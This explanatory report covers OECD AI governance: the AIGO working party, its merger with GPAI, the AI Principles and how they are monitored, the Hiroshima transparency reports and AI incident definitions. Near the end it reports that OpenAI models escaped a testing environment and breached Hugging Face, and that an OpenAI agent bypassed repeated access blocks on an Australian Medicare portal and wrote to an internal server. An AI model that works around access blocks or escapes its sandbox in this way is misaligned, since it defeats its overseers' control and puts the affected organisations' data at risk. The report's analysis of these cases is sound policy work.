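# The OECD Working Party on AI Governance and the merger with the Global Partnership on AI

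## What is the OECD's working party on AI, and who takes part in it?

The Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance (AIGO) is a group of government officials who direct the AI policy work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its delegates compare what their governments are doing about AI and steer the OECD's AI research. Their main task is to help countries apply the OECD AI Principles, a set of non-binding commitments from 2019. The OECD created the working party in 2022. In July 2024 it merged this work with that of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), until then a separate initiative with its own members and experts. The merged body kept the GPAI name and now has 46 member countries, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

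### How the OECD works

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris with 38 member countries, most of them wealthy democracies. It collects statistics, publishes policy research and gives governments a place to agree on common standards. The European Union takes part in this work but is not a member. In a submission to a United Nations advisory body on AI, the OECD (2024) described its primary function as "a forum for expert analysis and sharing of best practice".

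The OECD Council consists of the member countries' ambassadors and the European Commission. It oversees committees, each of which has one or more working parties on particular subjects (OECD, 2023). AIGO belongs to the Digital Policy Committee (DPC), which dates from 1982 and was called the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP) until 2024. The DPC also has working parties on digital security and on data governance and privacy. Groups of outside experts advise AIGO but do not make decisions. The OECD Secretariat, the permanent staff, serves every level and writes most of the documents.

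Members decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no member objects. This gives each government a good deal of leverage over the wording and helps explain why OECD standards tend to be general. The Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, or Recommendations, which are not legally binding. The AI Principles are a Recommendation. According to the notes that accompany the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a Recommendation is a political commitment, with an expectation that Adherents "will do their best to implement" it. An Adherent is any country, OECD member or not, that has formally accepted the text.

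Lawyers call this soft law. Any pressure on a government comes from other governments. Officials report what they have done, read what others have done, and borrow what seems to work.

### From a foresight forum to a working party

The OECD's policy work on AI began with a Technology Foresight Forum in 2016 and a conference in 2017. In May 2018 the committee agreed to form a group of experts to work out what AI principles might contain. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 under Wonki Min, a Korean vice-minister who also chaired the committee.

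The OECD lists 55 members of the group. Of these, 33 represented a country or the European Commission, nine represented organisations of business, labour, civil society or engineers, and 13 were invited, including Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, and Verity Harding of DeepMind. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also sent people, although none of the three belongs to the OECD. One subgroup considered what AI is and another considered the life cycle of an AI system, and the Recommendation defines both terms. The committee turned the group's final paper into a draft Recommendation, approved it at a special meeting in March 2019 and sent it to the Council, which adopted it that May. The OECD's *In-Depth Evaluation of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy* (2023) later described this way of working as good practice for other committees.

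The abbreviation AIGO still causes confusion because the 2018 expert group, the AI Group of experts at the OECD, also used it. That group was informal and finished its work before the Principles existed. In documents from 2018 or 2019, AIGO means those experts, but since 2022 it has normally meant the working party of government delegates.

In July 2019 the committee decided to keep using outside experts and to create the OECD.AI Network of Experts (ONE AI), which first met in early 2020. The committee has renewed the network's mandate every year since, according to the OECD's 2024 terms of reference for the group.

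The OECD also launched OECD.AI, its online AI Policy Observatory, in February 2020. Business groups had commented on the plans. USCIB, an American business association, reported that a two-day meeting had produced "no concrete outputs" but plenty of feedback, which the Secretariat would use to revise the plans before the committee saw them in November.

OECD.AI is a site where governments drafting AI policy can look up what others have tried. Its main part is a database of national strategies, laws and programmes, which the OECD runs jointly with the European Commission. Secretariat staff update it as information comes in and survey national contact points every six months. The database now holds entries from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, according to its entry on the OECD's *Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO)*. The site also publishes data on trends in AI.

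One group within ONE AI studied national AI policies. In June 2021 it published a report on how countries were carrying out the Principles' recommendations to governments. In early 2022 (March, according to the OECD's timeline), the committee made this group an official OECD body, the working party. ONE AI's groups are not covered by the rules for official bodies and cannot take official decisions or issue guidance in the OECD's name. A working party can direct staff and approve work because its delegates represent their governments.

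### What the working party may do

On its page about the working party, the OECD sets out a mandate to oversee the committee's programme on AI, which covers:

- analysis of how countries design, carry out, monitor and evaluate their AI policies and action plans;
- AI impact assessment, and approaches to trustworthy and accountable AI;
- the measurement and data work behind OECD.AI's pages on trends;
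- foresight on AI and related emerging technologies.

The working party also has standing tasks. It helps countries apply OECD standards on AI and gives them a forum for exchanging experience. It develops tools and guidance, including OECD.AI and GlobalPolicy.AI, a website that several international organisations share. It helps governments work with companies and other groups to assess and manage AI risks, and it reaches out to non-member countries. The page also lists two narrower topics, natural language technologies and AI sandboxes (controlled settings for trying out new systems).

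The Council also names the working party in the current version of the Recommendation. It instructs the Digital Policy Committee, "through its Working Party on AI Governance", to continue the AI work and improve its measurement, write practical guidance, run the forum, and report back to the Council on the Recommendation's progress.

Nothing in either list gives the working party power over anyone. It cannot make law, inspect a company, demand to see a model, order a product off the market or punish a government that accepts the Principles and then ignores them. Its influence depends on officials finding its work useful enough to use in their own governments.

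How often they do is hard to measure. The evaluation of the parent committee covers 2009 to 2020, before the working party began. Based on the OECD's own survey data, it rated the direct policy impact of the committee's products as moderate, but policymakers the evaluators interviewed took a more favourable view.

### Delegates and stakeholders

OECD member governments and the committee's partner countries nominate the delegates, who are mainly the officials responsible for AI policy at home. A smaller group of delegates, the Bureau, helps the chair between meetings. A GPAI concept note on the merger (2024) lists the Bureau's members as of June 2024: the Slovak Republic as chair, with Canada, Colombia, the European Union, Germany, Israel, Japan, Korea, Mexico, Slovenia, Switzerland, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

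The Slovak chair was Juraj Čorba, a digital regulation specialist at the country's Ministry of Informatization. He had led Slovakia's expert-level negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, according to the OECD's *Juraj Čorba* profile. That overlap is useful to a body with no legal powers, because the people who discuss a definition at the OECD may also negotiate binding law elsewhere.

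This format only works if officials from national capitals attend, however. The evaluation found that fewer of them had travelled to meetings of the committee and several of its working parties than in the three years before the review period, and its first recommendation was to find out why. A diplomat posted to Paris can attend instead, but is less likely to know how a national AI programme runs day to day. The finding predates AIGO, so it points to a weakness of the format but does not directly measure attendance at the working party.

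The European Commission takes part alongside the governments, as do four stakeholder bodies:

| Body | Whom it represents |
|---|---|
| Business at OECD (BIAC) | Companies and employers |
| Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) | Trade unions |
| Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC) | Civil society groups |
| Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC) | The internet's technical community |

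These bodies join the discussion and nominate experts, but only governments count toward consensus at the OECD. The GPAI note says this explicitly about the merged body, where stakeholders are observers who contribute "without decision-making powers".

Business at OECD's own digital policy committee meets online twice a month, and its members attend the twice-yearly meetings of the OECD's Digital Policy Committee and sessions of the working parties, according to Business at OECD's *Digital Policy Committee*. Business at OECD also publishes position papers, including one in 2022 on how companies apply the AI Principles.

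Some participants stay involved for years. Barry O'Brien, a government affairs executive at IBM, represented business in the 2018 expert group. He later chaired the AI steering group at Business at OECD, which nominated him for the merged body's Steering Group in 2025, according to the OECD's *Barry O'Brien* profile. Business had four seats in the 2018 group, unions and civil society had two each, and the technical community had one. The evaluators found that business, union and civil society representatives were satisfied with their part in the committee's work, but advised the committee to periodically review the role of civil society organisations and keep the interests they represent in balance.

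### The expert groups

By mid-2024 ONE AI had six groups, on risk and accountability; incidents; data and privacy; computing and climate; AI futures; and an index for measuring trustworthy AI. Under the 2024 terms of reference, each group meets online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. Membership lasts one year and is renewable. The OECD does not pay members for their time and usually does not cover their travel.

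Each member country may nominate up to two experts per group, and each stakeholder body may appoint up to two. Countries can sometimes add observers beyond this limit. Observers differ from members only in that members get priority for seats when space is short at an in-person meeting. The group's co-chairs decide which nominees to invite, and they or the Secretariat can bring in other specialists.

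The co-chairs aim for full consensus, which means that nobody speaks against a text in its final meetings or through official channels. If they can't reach it, rough consensus is enough. The terms of reference describe this as agreement by a broad majority but set the threshold at half the participants plus one, so in a group of 40 a text could go forward with 19 people against it. Without rough consensus, the Secretariat may still use the discussion in a report, as long as it describes the disagreement neutrally.

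The Secretariat's staff propose the co-chairs, prepare the agendas with them, keep the record and draft the reports. Governments have the final say on what is published, but the staff who draft a report probably have much of the everyday influence over it.

### How a report reaches publication

The Expert Group on AI Futures, which began work in 2023, shows how government delegates, staff and experts work together. Its co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Michael Schönstein, a German official who had been a member of the 2018 expert group. The staff drew up the group's proposed vision from feedback by the working party's government delegates, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023). The experts then met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said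 it. The group's planned work included a closing report on risks and governance, with policy recommendations.

For a report of this kind, the Secretariat writes the draft and presents it to the working party and the committee. In the fuller process that the GPAI note describes for the merged body, staff first prepare an outline with the experts and take it to the Steering Group, which can comment but not decide. They then take it to the Plenary, the meeting of all member countries, for comment. Staff write the full text in consultation with the experts and submit it to the Plenary, whose delegates receive documents three weeks ahead. The delegates can ask for changes, or they can approve the text and declassify it, which lifts the restriction on circulating it. The Secretariat publishes the text only after the delegates have approved and declassified it.

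The Council must adopt any change to the Principles. When governments wanted to update the definition of an AI system in 2023, the committee and the working party met jointly on 16 October, and the committee approved a draft. The Council adopted the new wording on 8 November.

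## What do the OECD AI Principles ask of governments, and who checks?

The OECD AI Principles are ten statements in the Recommendation that the OECD Council adopted on 22 May 2019. Five set out values for anyone who builds or runs AI systems, and five are recommendations to governments. An Adherent agrees to promote the values and to follow the recommendations in its own policies. Most of the checking consists of governments reporting on themselves.

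### The ten principles

The values apply mainly to "AI actors", the organisations and people who play an active part in developing, deploying or operating a system. In the OECD's current wording, they come to this:

- AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality and protecting the environment.
- AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights, democratic values, fairness and privacy, with safeguards such as human oversight.
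- AI actors should be open about their systems. People should know when they are dealing with AI, and anyone it affects badly should have enough information to challenge the output.
- AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives, even under foreseeable misuse.
- AI actors should be accountable for how their systems work, keep data and decisions traceable, and manage risks at every stage.

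Governments, for their part, should:

- invest in AI research and encourage companies to do the same;
- widen access to data, computing power and connectivity;
- let developers test systems in controlled settings, and adapt existing rules where AI requires it;
- teach people to work with AI, and support workers who lose their jobs to it;
- cooperate with other countries, including on technical standards and comparable statistics.

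Hardly any of this is testable. Governments "should consider long-term public investment" in research, so a government that considered it and decided against it would still comply. Qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "consistent with the state of the art" soften many of the other provisions. The Recommendation sets no deadlines or spending targets, and no threshold for how much human oversight is enough.

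### From 42 countries to 46

The 2018 expert group did the preparatory work, and 42 countries accepted the finished text at the OECD's ministerial meeting. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists them as the 36 countries then in the OECD, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The OECD describes the Recommendation as the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

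By December 2023 there were 46 Adherents, according to the OECD's implementation report to its Council (OECD, 2024). Colombia and Costa Rica had joined the OECD in the meantime, and Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine had accepted the text without becoming members.

At their Osaka summit in June 2019, G20 leaders welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the Recommendation. This gave the Principles a wider audience, including China, India and Russia, which belong to the G20 but were not among the 46 Adherents. But welcoming a text at a summit commits a government to less than adherence does.

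### What counts as an AI system

The Recommendation also defines an AI system, and lawmakers have copied this part of it most directly. The Council revised the definition in November 2023:

| | 2019 wording | 2023 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Input | Not mentioned | The system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
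| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | Adds "content" |
| What the outputs influence | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Differences between systems | Levels of autonomy | Levels of autonomy "and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The change to objectives deals with systems that learn from data. Such a system can end up with a goal that nobody wrote down, and under the 2019 wording a developer could have argued that the system had no human-defined objective and so fell outside the definition.

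The new reference to input makes clear that a system works from something it receives, such as a typed question or a sensor reading, which a person or another machine may supply. The word "content" makes clear that the definition covers generative AI, since a picture or an essay is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. A smaller change replaced "real" with "physical", both to match other international texts and for clarity, since events in a virtual environment also have real effects on people. The word "adaptiveness" covers systems that keep changing after their release, such as speech software that adjusts to its user's voice.

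The timing of the OECD's update helped its new definition spread. EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in December 2023, a month after the OECD settled the wording. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, finished drafting its convention on AI in March 2024. In the report to its own Council, the OECD counted both as having adopted the updated definition.

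The convention repeats the OECD's two sentences with only trivial changes, such as "may influence" instead of "can influence".

The AI Act's definition has the same core, but it also includes autonomy and adaptiveness, which the OECD mentions in a separate sentence about how systems vary. Under the Act, an AI system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The phrase about autonomy is close to the OECD's own wording from 2019, but because the Act puts it in the definition, a court could treat some autonomy as a condition that a product must meet before the Act applies to it. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional.

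### What the 2024 revision added

Ministers revised the Principles on 3 May 2024, largely in response to generative AI. The 2019 text gave "capacity for human determination" as an example of a safeguard. The new version refers to human agency and oversight, and says safeguards should also cover deliberate or accidental misuse and use outside a system's intended purpose.

Two of the principles cover information integrity, meaning people's ability to find accurate and varied sources. The principle on respect for democratic values now includes dealing with misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies. The safety principle calls for mechanisms to strengthen information integrity "where technically feasible". Both passages require respect for freedom of expression, but neither includes a way to settle a conflict between the two aims.

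The most important addition for AI safety is that people should be able to override, repair or safely take out of service a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. The OECD linked this clause to discussions about humans losing control of AI systems, a central topic at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023. Forty-six governments have endorsed the clause, but the mechanisms for doing this need only be in place "as appropriate". The clause also does not specify who decides that a system's behaviour is undesired, or whether the developer or the organisation using the system must be able to stop it.

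Ministers also moved the provisions on traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, because those provisions apply to every kind of risk. They added intellectual property and labour rights to the list of risks. They also changed "bias" to "harmful bias", reasoning that not all bias leads to unfairness. Developers should now explain what their systems can and cannot do and, where feasible, where the data came from. Other additions cover environmental sustainability, open-source tools and cooperation with suppliers.

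### How the OECD monitors the Principles

The main monitoring tool is the twice-yearly survey behind the OECD.AI policy database. Governments fill in a standard form with details such as a policy's budget and the groups it is meant to reach, so each entry begins with what a government chose to report about itself.

Staff have used this material in a series of reports. The first, in 2021, described how Adherents were designing and coordinating AI policy. The second, in 2023, added a survey of the AI-specific laws then under discussion. The third was the 2024 report to the Council, which the Recommendation had required within five years. The committee prepared it through the working party, so the governments under review helped to prepare it.

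By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. Adherents and the European Union had reported 850 of them. Of the 46 Adherents, 41 had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one. In 2017 only a few countries had such a strategy.

The OECD found that evidence indicated progress on each of the ten principles. The Principles set no baseline or target, so almost any new programme counts in a country's favour, and a different finding would have been hard to reach. The evidence consists mostly of examples, such as a French scheme to help small firms adopt AI, Portugal's use of AI against illegal fishing, and a Dutch rule that public authorities must assess the effect of their algorithms on fundamental rights.

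The report's detailed findings show more of the shortcomings. Figures on public spending for AI research were imprecise and hard to compare. Few Adherents had mapped how much computing power they had or needed. Efforts to track AI's effect on jobs appeared limited, and few countries yet monitored and evaluated their own AI strategies. This lack of evaluation is awkward for the OECD, because a government that has not evaluated its strategy can report that it has one but not whether it works.

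In December 2023, the OECD sent the working party's delegates a questionnaire to learn about difficulties. Most Adherents reported benefits from adhering, and a few were neutral. The main complaint was that the values are too general to turn into practical measures. Some governments also lacked technical knowledge or money. Delegates asked for detailed guidance, training for policymakers and help with drafting policies, and several wanted the Principles translated into technical standards and certification. Some also recommended a mechanism, with benchmarks, for monitoring and reporting on progress, which suggests they considered the existing survey insufficient.

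The report's findings on advanced AI are weak evidence of what Adherents as a whole believe. According to the notes beneath its two charts, 17 respondents identified the main opportunities from generative AI and only seven identified the main risks. Yet the report states that "most Adherents" saw disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks. If that sentence is based on the chart, "most" could mean as few as four of 46 governments. The findings may still be right, since other surveys of officials might well produce a similar list.

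Several respondents said the Principles would not be enough to deal with AI risks without further measures such as regulation. One wanted more work on whether the Principles are effective at all against the risks of frontier systems, the most capable models.

The next report to the Council is due by May 2029. After that, the revised Recommendation requires a report only every ten years, which is a long time in AI policy. The committee can report more often, and the survey continues in the meantime.

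### The OECD.AI Index

On 19 February 2026 the OECD published a more systematic tool, the OECD.AI Index. It combines 28 indicators into a score for each OECD member country (OECD, 2026). The Index has five components, one for each recommendation to governments, and each component has several subcomponents. Staff convert every subcomponent to a scale from 0 to 1 and average the results.

The published scores cover 2023 and 2024. They differ markedly between countries and between components, according to *ОЕСР* (2026), a summary by Ukraine's national repository of academic texts (НРАТ). Russo, Mollins and Rispal report in a chapter on the Estonian economy that Estonia scored roughly the same as the OECD average in 2024 and higher than Latvia and Poland. They say its strengths lie in its public policy environment, and also point to its strong AI research relative to its population and its use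 of AI in government.

The Index improves on a count of initiatives because it applies one method to every country, but its scope is narrower than first intended. An earlier project page, the OECD's *AI Index*, described a plan to build on all ten principles and inform the 2024 review. The finished version came out almost two years after that review and covers only the five recommendations to governments. A country's score therefore does not directly measure how well companies there respect human rights or keep their systems safe.

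The OECD does not intend the Index as a ranking or an absolute measure of implementation, and it advises care in comparing one year with the next because the indicators may change. It is also hard to tell from the Index whether the Principles work, since a country with good universities and plenty of computing power will tend to score well even if the Recommendation has had no influence on its government.

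### Have the Principles changed anything?

The clearest evidence of the Principles' influence is the definition of an AI system, which shares wording with the definitions in the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention. This gives the non-binding OECD text some indirect legal force, because its wording now helps determine which products EU law covers.

Explicit citations are good evidence that officials knew the OECD's work and found it useful to mention. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that they had drawn on the Principles in their national strategies. Denmark and Ireland used them in guidelines for the public sector, and the United Kingdom based the principles in its 2023 white paper on the OECD's. In the United States, the standards agency NIST used the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems in its guidance on risk. But a government may cite an international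 standard to lend authority to a policy it had already chosen.

The number of policies is much weaker evidence. Some of the measures in the 2024 report are older than the Principles they supposedly implement. The report lists a French law from 2016 under transparency and an Estonian language technology programme that began in 2018 under digital infrastructure. These policies are consistent with the Principles but cannot have resulted from them.

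A comparison with non-Adherents doesn't settle the matter either. The database averages roughly 18 initiatives for each Adherent and the EU, and about seven for each of the other jurisdictions. But Adherents are richer on average, and their officials have closer ties to the people who run the survey. National strategies have also continued to spread well beyond the Adherents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of AI trends unconnected with the OECD's Index, found particular momentum among lower-income economies, few of which are Adherents. Many governments would probably have written an AI strategy after 2017 with or without the OECD.

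Policies that governments report can also lapse or be revoked. The 2024 report discussed Canada's proposed AI and Data Act at length, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. That month, President Trump revoked the 2023 US executive order on AI, another of the report's examples. Stanford HAI describes a wider shift towards deregulation in US federal policy. These changes did not require the United States to give up its status as an Adherent.

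Outside ratings provide only a limited check. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, publishes an annual assessment of national AI policies, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, which covered 80 countries in 2025. One of its criteria is whether a country has endorsed the OECD Principles. Endorsement automatically raises a country's score, so the score can't show whether endorsement made a difference.

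Comparing the rules themselves is more informative. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation around the world, did this using the OECD Principles as a common framework. It found that governments emphasise different principles, impose different requirements in pursuit of the same principle, and define the same requirement differently. A company that operates in several countries may therefore have to do different things in each, even where the rules all use the same word, such as transparency.

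The OECD might not regard that as a failure. It wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time", and the Recommendation tells governments to focus on outcomes and to make their rules interoperable, meaning compatible enough to work together. On this view, countries with different legal traditions can agree on aims and vocabulary long before they could agree on a treaty. The EU has passed a single law for all sectors, while the United Kingdom and Israel chose to leave most of the work to existing regulators, and all three could start from the same text. Flexibility also makes the text quicker to revise. The Council adopted the new definition about three weeks after the committee approved it, whereas a treaty that national parliaments had to ratify would almost certainly take much longer.

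This is a good argument for having the Principles, and the uptake of the definition supports it, but it does less to show that the Principles restrain anyone. A text that suits both the EU's regulation and Washington's deregulation leaves the difficult choices to national governments. The Adherents who asked the OECD for more specific guidance seem to recognize this.

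## What has the OECD built to help manage AI risks?

Much of the OECD's work on AI risk supplies the practical detail that several Adherents found missing from the Principles. The main products are a questionnaire that AI companies answer publicly, a monitor that gathers news reports of AI incidents, and research on advanced systems. The questionnaire is voluntary, so its results depend heavily on which companies take part and how candid they are.

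### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in May 2023 in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. That September the OECD published a stocktake based on a questionnaire to the seven governments, which ranked disinformation, intellectual property infringement and threats to privacy among the main risks. In December G7 ministers adopted policies that included a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. In March 2024 they committed to monitoring the code's use with the OECD's help, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues describe in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), the main outside review of the scheme.

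The code has 11 actions. Under them, a developer should:

- find and reduce risks before release, and keep looking for vulnerabilities and misuse afterwards;
- publish what its systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and disclose its risk policies;
- invest in security, help people identify AI-generated content, and protect personal data and intellectual property;
- prioritise safety research, work on global problems such as health and climate change, and support technical standards.

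The OECD turned these actions into 39 questions under seven themes: risk evaluation, risk management and security, public transparency, internal governance and incidents, content authentication, safety research, and human and global interests. After a pilot in summer 2024, it launched the questionnaire on 7 February 2025, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

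The OECD published 25 reports that year. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, as did several large Japanese companies, a few very small firms and a Korean preparatory school. Microsoft's report was 60 pages long and Anthropic's was 10.

*How are AI developers managing risks?*, by Perset and Fialho Esposito of the Secretariat, analysed the first 20 reports. Many organisations described adversarial testing, in which people or other AI systems try to make a model misbehave. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. The OECD's summary of the findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, says that most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few used technical markers such as watermarks. Several participants found that writing the report helped their legal, technical and executive staff agree on who was responsible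 for what.

Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed others, and found most responses "high-level and difficult to verify". Most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from plans. They described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or results. This was partly because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which organisations could answer without explaining how. Some leading developers also relied on links to their own documents, which they can later change.

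The survey used a convenience sample, so it is a poor guide to the wider industry's views, but the criticism of the reports does not depend on the survey. There is also little reason to suspect hostility towards the companies. The review was published by the Brookings Institution, which receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the review's authors has since joined Amazon Web Services.

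### Who reports now

The OECD launched a revised version on 28 May 2026. It combines tick-box answers with free text and has separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that deploy AI. It also covers AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. These changes make it easier to compare reports but don't help readers verify them.

More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version, according to the OECD (2026). By late November, about 20 of them had a report on the OECD's list. The OECD received 31 reports between June and September, including some from organisations that had made no pledge, and published them in October. Four small organisations have reported since. Nine of the 31 reports came from France, which had produced none in 2025. France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch, which probably explains much of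 the increase.

Participation by leading developers is uneven:

| Developer | 2025 | 2026, to late November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Reported | Reported |
| Google | Reported | Probably reported |
| Amazon | Reported | No report, despite a pledge |
| Cohere | No report | Reported |
| Mistral | No report | No report, despite a pledge |
| Meta, xAI | No report | No report |
| DeepSeek and other Chinese developers | Not eligible | Not eligible |

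Chinese companies are ineligible because an organisation must be based in an OECD country, a GPAI country or another Adherent. Meta and xAI could take part but have not.

Some of the companies that outsiders have most reason to worry about have not filed reports. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of grades from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which has filed. Anthropic, which earned the highest grade, has filed twice. A voluntary scheme is likely to attract companies that already have safety work to report.

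### What the reports show about agents

The OECD's December 2026 blog post *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of them report specific practices for identifying the risks, and 16 describe how they address agents when managing risk over a system's life. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach and the other software it connects to.

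That last figure matters because how dangerous an agent is depends heavily on its access. A model that can do little damage in a chat window may be able to delete files or make payments once someone connects it to the right tools. One very small company reported checking what each tool "could do without human action". The other 18 organisations may do something similar without having mentioned it, so the figure is only a rough guide to what companies do.

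### Does anyone verify the answers?

According to the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that an organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They may ask for non-public evidence, and the OECD may delist an organisation whose conduct contradicts its report. But staff do not check whether the answers are true, so they would mostly have to learn of a false report from journalists, customers or whistleblowers.

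It is fair to object that the reports prove little, because a company can describe its controls accurately and those controls can still fail. OpenAI had had a report on the OECD's site for more than a year when, in 2026, its models escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The OECD states on its list of reports that taking part in the framework is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. In its summary, it argues that the framework helps companies learn from one another and that readers should treat the reports as good-faith contributions to openness. Ranking the reports could penalise honesty and drive participants away.

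Companies have an obvious interest in making that argument. Several participants strongly objected when researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a post on the OECD's site by academics who had interviewed 11 of the first reporting organisations. Still, the concern is reasonable, because a company that expects a bad score can decline to report.

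Disclosing audit results could make the reports more credible without ranking them. Bogen and colleagues recommend that each report identify which parts an independent auditor has checked, when, and what the auditor found. Readers could then see which claims had been tested, and a company with weak practices would lose nothing by reporting honestly.

Binding law may also help a little, because a company that reuses evidence prepared for EU regulators has some reason to keep its public answers to the questionnaire consistent with that evidence. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, compared the questionnaire with the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, two outside contributors report that 80% of the questions touch on EU requirements. Of those, 58% align strongly or partly, or about 46% of all the questions.

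### What counts as an AI incident

Company reports describe how organisations intend to prevent harm. The OECD's work on incidents concerns what happens when prevention fails. Countries can't pool their evidence if each counts different events, so in May 2024 the OECD proposed common terms in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024):

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI incident | An event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury or harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment |
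| Serious AI incident | An incident that leads to death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious violation of those rights or laws; or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
| AI hazard | An event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident |

The OECD applies these terms in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, the monitor automatically collects and classifies reports from news outlets around the world. AI also writes the summaries. Each entry carries a notice that it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

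Automatic collection makes the monitor fast but its entries a poor basis for counting incidents. On 28 July 2026 the monitor gained two entries on the Hugging Face breach. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) mentions four other platforms, while its *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) mentions a customer account at a cloud computing company. A third entry followed in August, so anyone who added up entries without checking them could count the same episode three times.

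The hazard category is also broad. One entry, the OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026), is based on a security company's warning that poorly controlled agents could plausibly lead to breaches. Even if correct, the warning is a different kind of evidence from an actual breach.

### The Medicare breach

A case from Australia shows how the definitions work. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines bypassed repeated access blocks and entered non-public areas of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached individual patient records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal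 Access* (2026).

An AI system was clearly involved, so the classification depends on whether the breach caused harm. Nothing in these accounts suggests injury or disruption of health services. Access to patient records could have violated privacy rights, but OpenAI found no sign of such access. The breach was therefore an AI incident only if unauthorised access to a server counts as harm to property. If the definition requires actual damage, it was a hazard.

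The monitor's August entry on the Hugging Face breach, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), took the broader view and treated unauthorised access as both a security breach and property harm. By the same reasoning, the Medicare breach was an incident, though not a serious one on the known facts.

That result is defensible, but it misses much of what made the case worrying. The definitions classify an event by the harm that followed. They give no extra weight to an agent repeatedly working around access blocks, although that behavior is useful evidence about whether people can control such systems and might expose more sensitive files next time.

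The case also shows the main weakness of relying on news reports. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not notify Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September, and that the government's disclosure reached the press later that month. The monitor therefore had no news to collect for about three months. Emails and texts later revealed delays within the government too, according to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

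### A common form for reporting incidents

In February 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. It sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, including the harm, the people affected and the system involved. Countries can adapt it to their own laws. If several countries adopted it, officials could compare cases across countries and see whether the same kind of system was failing in more than one.

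However, the framework creates no duty to report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* uses the Hugging Face case to show that existing laws leave gaps. Californian officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

Investigators may also need records which companies are reluctant to publish. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that public data leaves out an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes as it works) and its browser history. In the Medicare case, such records might show whether the agent recognised the blocks as prohibitions or treated them as technical faults. A shared form helps here only if someone has the authority to obtain the records.

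### Research on advanced AI

The Expert Group on AI Futures published its main report in November 2024, setting out ten priority benefits, ten priority risks and ten policy priorities. The risks included more sophisticated cyberattacks, a race between developers that leaves too little investment in safety, concentration of power, and systems whose objectives do not match what people want. The policies included clearer liability for harm, limits on certain "red line" uses, and more research on safety.

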